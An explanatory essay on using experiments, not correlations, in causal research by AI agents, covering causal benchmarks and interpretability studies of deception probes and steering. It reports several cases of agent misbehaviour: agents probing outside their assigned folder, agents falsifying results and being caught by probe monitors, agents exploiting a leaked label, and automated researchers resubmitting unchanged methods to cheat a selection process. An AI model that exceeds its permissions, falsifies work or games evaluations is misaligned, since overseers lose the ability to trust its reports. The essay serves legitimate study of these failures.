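| The records leave out some units | Compare experiments instead of records | 56% |
| The correlation has the wrong sign | Move the control the other way | 56% |
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | Find that control and the right dose | 83% |
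| A control improves the reading but not the true result | Ignore that control | 78% |
| Too much is as bad as too little | Find the dose in between | 72% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | Fix both | 6% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | Use them together | 61% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treat by subgroup and fix a second cause | 6% |

Astra's repair and explanation both passed in 43% of systems. GPT-6.1 Sol came next with 32%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 17%. These figures are rough because there were only 54 systems, and Sol's rate varied from 22% to 43% over three runs.

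In its first run, Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94% of systems, but it tried a working repair in only half. Its failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Across all models, agents that tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time. They could recognise a good result, so the main difficulty was choosing experiments that would produce one.

### Testing one thing at a time

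*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with random names. The agents can buy passive records or experiments. Across 3,779 scored episodes with 13 models, the paper traces 94.5% of the errors to experimental design, such as never testing a variable, using too few cases, or changing one variable without holding the others fixed. As with coffee and sleep, an experiment that doesn't hold the other variables fixed measures the total effect, which can make an indirect cause look direct.

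The scoring partly explains the 94.5%. It counts each error only at the earliest step that failed, so an agent that never tests a variable can't also be counted as misreading the result. A separate experiment gives clearer evidence. Given data from controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in 9 of 15. If the runs are independent and the kind of data made no difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in twelve. If the gap is real, the agent also had trouble noticing that the uncontrolled results were evidence about a different question.

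A larger budget made the agent more accurate, but it still rarely ran controlled experiments. With 125 times the budget, its rate of exactly right answers rose from 17% to 78%. The share of errors due to untested variables fell from 90% to zero, while the share due to uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%. Even at the largest budget, the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes. Given a few basic statistical tools, the same agent did better on the original budget than it had on the largest one, by analysing cheap passive records. This works because these worlds have no hidden variables, so the agent can adjust for the other variables instead of holding them fixed. With a hidden confounder, the adjustment could fail.

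In DrugTargetWorld, the leading agents gained almost nothing from a larger budget for experiments. Compared with having no experiments, a $2 million budget raised Opus 5's mean score by 0.13 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.07. The agents spent more than 90% of the money, and about half their experiments tested true drivers, but they found 65% and 60% of the drivers respectively, about the same as without experiments. Margolis and colleagues think that most of the remaining errors involved drivers the agents had never identified as candidates. Confirming a protein already on the list doesn't correct those errors.

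Real experiments might help even less, because the simulated knockdown shows an effect of exactly zero for every harmless protein except one planted as a trap. Each agent also ran only once per world and budget, so the score differences are uncertain.

### Simple procedures do almost as well

A short program ranked ACED's controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. It repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Choosing controls and doses at random repaired 13%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from screening with passive data before experimenting, which takes no special insight. However, the program explained its repairs poorly and, like the agents, couldn't handle separate causes or subgroups.

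In Causal Discovery Bench, a standard procedure found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. The procedure screens the variables, runs one controlled test on each, and corrects for the number of tests. With a fifth of the budget, it succeeded in only 60 of 300 trials, so it needs a budget large enough for adequate samples.

Such procedures can also help the agents themselves. When Liu and colleagues limited how much an agent could buy at once, the share of exactly right answers rose from 21% to 64%, apparently because the limit kept the agent from spending too much on one test. When given five-step written instructions, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. Their success rates were then 87%, 73% and 40%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the instructions.

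For now, a laboratory that gives an agent an experimental budget would probably benefit from setting the screening rule and minimum sample sizes beforehand. The benchmarks put agents at a disadvantage, though. ACED assigns each control's role at random, so knowing how greenhouses work doesn't help. In a real greenhouse, an agent might use that knowledge to rule out half the controls before testing anything.

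An agent can find something that works without knowing why it works. Only 55% of the working repairs in ACED came with a correct explanation. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *CausalGame* (2026), agents design drones but see the damage only on those that return. In some scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy detect a drone, so most survivors have broken antennas. An agent that reinforces the antenna because it seems fragile will lose more drones.

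The best of 30 models reached 68% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, so most successful designs probably came from trial and error. Some agents worked out the hidden scenario from a label the simulator leaked, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 points until the team fixed the leak. Causal reasoning was the only part of the report score that predicted whether a design would do as well in the final test as during exploration.

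### Where experiments fall short

A well-run experiment can still measure the wrong outcome. Each world in DrugTargetWorld contains a protein that makes heart scans look better but increases deaths. An experiment that measured only the scans would make the protein look like an excellent drug target. Claude Opus 5 wrongly named it as a driver in 44 of 60 episodes, though it warned in 30 of those that the protein was harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed the protein was beneficial every time it named it.

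In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. In a trial, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Researchers found this harm because they had chosen to measure survival as well as heartbeat.

A short experiment can also miss a slow effect. The cheaper experiment in DrugTargetWorld shows only the first visit, so it can't detect a driver protein that acts over five years. An agent that bought it to test such a protein might take the result as evidence against a true cause. Any report of "no effect" should therefore include the length of the experiment.

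An average can hide opposite effects in different people. If a treatment raises recovery by 10 points in 60% of patients and lowers it by 15 points in the other 40%, the average effect is zero, and even a very large trial that measures only the average will find no effect. Detecting a ten-point difference between the effects in two halves of the population takes about 1,560 people per arm, four times as many as detecting a ten-point average effect. The agent also has to know which trait divides the patients. In ACED, hardly any agent managed both to treat by subgroup and to fix the second cause.

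Bias can return after randomisation if some cases disappear before the measurement. Suppose two groups each contain 50 strong cells and 50 weak ones, and suppressing a gene in one group kills 40 of its weak cells. Of the 60 survivors, 50 are strong, or 83%, compared with 50% in the other group. Someone who measured only survivors might conclude that suppressing the gene strengthens cells. Counting the dead cells would prevent the mistake.

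*Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013) gives an example in which even exhaustive experimentation doesn't determine the causal structure, and argues that experiments can't serve as a gold standard for causal discovery without further assumptions. This doesn't undermine the claim that a randomised experiment measures the total effect of the variable it changes.

Often the experiment is unethical, like assigning teenagers to smoke, or impossible, like assigning people their parents. Researchers can sometimes randomise something that influences the cause instead. For example, they can offer a random half of smokers help with quitting, then compare the two groups' health years later. The offer is an instrument, with the same limits as the lottery for the training course. When researchers can't do that either, they have to rely on bounds, assumptions and outside knowledge.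 Software is much easier to experiment on, since researchers can copy an AI model, change one part of it and run it again.

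## Research on AI systems themselves

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI models behave as people intend, also has plenty of passive data. Companies keep logs of conversations with their models, and evaluators publish test results for each new release. Researchers can also record a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. A research agent can search any of these for associations as easily as it can search hospital records, and hidden confounders are just as much of a problem.

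### What confounds the records

In conversation logs, the main confounder is who uses the model and why. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. Suppose that in such data, sessions with an expensive model succeeded no more often than sessions with a cheap one. The expensive model may be no better, or people may save it for their hardest problems.

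Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that having a language model play the user produces something closer to passive data, even though the researcher can decide which agent each simulated user meets. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start playing a serious athlete, while with the other coach it may play someone less active, so the two coaches end up with different clients. The team checked for this drift by asking the simulated users about traits that no coach could change, such as race, and found signs of it in several families of models. Specifying more of the relevant traits in advance reduced the drift.

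Developer, size and release date also confound comparisons across released models. If one developer uses a new training method in all its models and nobody else uses it, these comparisons can't separate the method's effect from the effects of everything else the developer does, even if the same models are tested on more questions.

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) avoided part of this problem by following many agents built on each model. They gave the same 18 tasks to 200 agents built on nine models. They called an agent curious if it opened a file in its folder that the task didn't need, and probing if it went beyond its assignment, for example by searching outside the folder. After they adjusted for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high once an agent had been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55).

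Adjusting for the model controls for its developer, size and date, but not for differences between runs of the same model. An agent that happens to begin with a plan to look around may both open extra files and leave the folder. If we treat the odds ratio as a risk ratio, a hidden factor that was 1.4 times as common among curious runs and made probing 1.4 times as likely could bring the lower end of the interval down to 1.

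Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could avoid a quarter of the probing, and they acknowledge unmeasured confounding. They compare curiosity to smoking, which researchers can't assign, and argue that an agent told to be curious shows only obedience. But an experimenter could delete the unneeded files from a random half of the folders and see whether probing falls. That would directly test something close to their proposal to limit the files an agent can open.

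### A good predictor that does nothing

A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that responds to something specific. Many features accompany a behaviour without producing it. Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions and tells it to play a swindler for half of them. The model answers those 500 falsely and the rest truthfully. The instruction activates two features, one for a swindler's voice and one that reverses the answer.

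The voice feature is active for 490 of the false answers and ten of the true ones, so it predicts false answers with 98% accuracy. When the researcher removes it, the model still gives 500 false answers, perhaps in a plainer style. Removing the reversal feature makes nearly all of them true. The causal graph is voice ← instruction → reversal → false answer, so the voice feature is correlated with false answers but doesn't cause them, just as gas use is correlated with frost but doesn't cause it.

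Researchers usually look for such features with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an accurate probe may be detecting a feature correlated with the intended one, and that later layers may never use what it detects.

*AgentDecept* (2026) contains an unusually clear case of a signal that predicts a behavior without causing it. Its probes are used to detect falsification by AI agents, but their input is the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replays the agents' recorded runs. On runs by Gemini, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it would score a random run with falsification above a random run without it about 98% of the time. GLM's activations can't have caused the falsification, because Gemini's runs had already been recorded when GLM replayed them.

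Such a probe can still be useful for monitoring, even if the feature it detects doesn't cause deception. At a threshold allowing 2% false alarms, it caught 57% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 19%. False alarms may be more common on unfamiliar text, since *Position* (2026) found that deception probes often react to harmless sarcasm or recitation. But anyone who wants to reduce deception needs to know what happens when the feature changes.

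### Changing the feature

Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer, and *w* the direction that represents a feature, scaled to length 1. Researchers commonly intervene in one of these ways:

- **Ablation** removes the feature, replacing *h* with h − (h·w)w.
- **Activation patching** replaces all or part of *h* with the activations from a different prompt.
- **Steering** adds some amount α of the feature, replacing *h* with h + αw.

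In each case, the researcher changes the activations from outside and then lets the later layers run. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) accordingly expresses steering in do-notation and classifies selecting features from ordinary runs as observational.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. On 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the true answer, ablating the probe's direction never restored it. Ablating a different direction, which represented the false answer, restored it on 11 of them. With so few prompts, ablating the probe's direction could still restore the true answer in up to about 11% of cases.

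In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues made a more detailed comparison. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Their probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe came from earlier work, and *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had already cautioned that such probes can't prove a causal account of how the model lies.

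The team broke the activations down into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The team then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| 16 features chosen by | Answers that changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
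|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 6% |
| A high place in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Alignment and how strongly each feature fires | 17.6% | 40% |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most closely aligned with the probe moved its reading about three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The probe is still relevant, since removing its whole direction changed 18% of the answers. The team also found the most effective set of 16 features by using the probe and accounting for how strongly each feature fires. But the features with the largest weights in a probe don't necessarily have the most effect on the model's answers.

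This is a weak test of deception, though, because the model mostly answered "True" whatever the statement. Tiwari and colleagues break down the changes for 800 cases, and in 710 of them the model's original answer was "True". Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 of those answers to "False" and four of the other 90 to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention changed the model's answers without making it more honest.

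Other comparisons also find little agreement. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three correlational measures of features with the effect of intervening on them, across five models and three reasoning tests. The average rank correlations were between 0 and 0.22. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied ten features that respond to people's names and found that the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

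Activations that predict a behavior can sometimes also be used to change it. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found activations that predict deception before an agent makes its decision, and steering based on them raised the share of honest runs above its initial 50%.

Even if ablating a feature changes nothing, the model may still use it. Another part of the model may compensate, making the total effect zero, as in the house with the thermostat. The test may also be unable to detect an effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that steering had no effect on a model that never answered truthfully in the relevant trials, and notes that those trials could only have shown an increase in truthful answers. The steering doses were also small, at most 8.6% of the typical activation size.

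### Which training data did it?

An agent that finds a bad habit in a model may also try to identify which training documents caused it. The methods that take the least compute search for training text that resembles the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks documents by similarity in the model's own representation and labels this "similarity not causation".

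*Influence functions* predict what would happen if a developer retrained a model without a given example. They use the model's gradients, which measure how its errors respond to small changes in its parameters. Because the prediction is about the effect of an intervention, the way to check it is to retrain the model without that example.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to find indirect evidence for 15 grammatical patterns in five models. Indirect evidence means sentences that help a model learn a pattern without being examples of it. For every pattern in every model, removing these sentences and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random set. It also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by word overlap or removing direct examples of the pattern. An agent that looked only for similar text would have missed the more important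 sentences. *DATE-LM* (2025) found a similar result for planted falsehoods. Removing the ten examples with the highest attribution scores for each falsehood, then retraining, reduced the false answers more than removing examples picked by simpler methods.

Influence scores aren't always this reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting the data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without sentences that carried a particular property. The examples with the highest scores were relevant on average but didn't always have that property. The choice of method matters too. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods and found low agreement between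 those that use different kinds of information. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple word overlap does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

Even exact retraining can mislead if it removes one example at a time. Suppose 50 documents state a fact, and a model needs only ten of them, in any combination, to learn it. Deleting any single document changes nothing, so each one appears to have no influence, although the model would not learn the fact if all 50 were deleted. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this leave-one-out approach can miss such group effects, and that its results depend on chance differences between training runs.

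### Why models are easier to study than people

The training-course file could never show how the same person would have fared with and without the course. With an AI model, a researcher can observe both results by running copies of the model on the same prompt with and without a change, so the researcher does not need to match prompts or adjust for their difficulty.

This also makes small experiments more precise. In the 800 cases above, the share of "True" answers fell by about 10 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points because each statement served as its own control. Two separate groups of 800 statements would have given a standard error of 1.8 points, and they would have needed to be 2.6 times as large to match the precision. To remove each of the 16,384 features in turn and test it on 800 statements, an agent would need about 13 million very short runs. That is a lot of computing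 but feasible, whereas no epidemiologist could randomise 16,384 exposures.

If the model's behaviour varies by chance, the researcher has to run each version more than once. In Jiang and Colditz's second study, on data analysis, when two agents built on the same model were given the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

### What the laboratories' agents did

The automated alignment research that Anthropic published in 2026 relied mainly on experiments. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described nine Claude agents that studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 97% of the gap in 800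 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents trained models with each method they proposed, and often removed components to see which ones mattered.

The agents also exploited correlations. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. In coding, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. These shortcuts did not show how to learn from a weak teacher, but they still worked on the harder problems the team had set aside to test generalisation. When the team tried one of the agents' best legitimate methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

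In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent first wrote a description of its method, which the system froze before any results came in. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

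The hidden benchmark is important because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If no method had any effect and each score had a standard error of two points, the best would still appear to beat the untrained model by about five points. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The team detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The remaining experiments are good evidence that certain training methods reduce these faults, but weaker evidence of what changed inside the models.

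### States the model never reaches

An intervention on activations can create a state that would never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it may trigger computations that the model never performs on ordinary inputs.

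Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how badly a search for effective interventions can mislead. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. The team then ran a standard search for interventions that switch the model's answer on a task where it chooses "he" or "she". For the more easily visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions depended mainly on the planted pathway. An agent that reported these interventions as showing the model's normal mechanism would usually be wrong.

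Such detours seem rarer in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models showed signs of a detour, although about 30% did in one test on Qwen2.5-7B. The low figures aren't conclusive, because the check can miss a detour in which every unit stays within its usual range.

### One name for several changes

Even a realistic intervention may not have a single effect. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives an invented example in which total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects the heart, and LDL, which harms it, so the effect of changing the total depends on how much each one changes.

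| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In an imagined population, a trial that set people's total cholesterol to "medium" could find a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on the drug or diet it used, and nothing in the trial would reveal the ambiguity. In passive data from the same population, the risk at medium cholesterol is 61%, which matches neither result. Randomisation gives the effect of the particular treatment used, but total cholesterol has no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range or answering "can't tell".

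"Deception" inside a language model may, like total cholesterol, combine things that have different effects. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) took directions from the activations of a model instructed to deceive, one from the end of the prompt and another from the response. It then subtracted them while the model omitted information without being told to deceive. The table shows a judge's average score for deception by omission.

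| Amount subtracted | Direction from the prompt | Direction from the response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.5 | 25.6 | 31.8 |
| 1.0 | 17.4 | 26.3 |
| 1.5 | 14.2 | 61.1 |

A researcher could call either direction "the deception direction", but at the largest dose one reduces omissions and the other increases them. An agent should therefore report which direction it changed, where and by how much, and should try several versions. If they all have the same effect, using the same name for them does little harm. Spirtes and Scheines describe such a case, in which both ways of reaching medium cholesterol carry the same risk.

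### What nobody can rerun

Retraining is the most direct test of what training data do, but it is practical only for models small enough to train repeatedly. Sindlinger and colleagues used at most 5.6 billion tokens. A developer can't afford to repeat a flagship model's full training run for every suspect group of documents, let alone several times each to average out random variation. Researchers have to experiment on smaller models or with short additional training and assume that the effects carry over, although the half-point gain on Sonnet 4 shows that they may not.

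Effects on society are even harder to measure. A company can randomise which model each user gets, or which option an agent recommends, as Anthropic did in its trial with causal-inference practitioners. But these experiments can miss how one person's use of AI affects other people. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half get an AI system to help with their applications. If 60 of them are hired, compared with 40 of the others, the experiment correctly shows a 20-point advantage. It doesn't show that the system increases employment, because there would still be only 100 jobs if everyone had it. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or industries, which no laboratory can do on its own.
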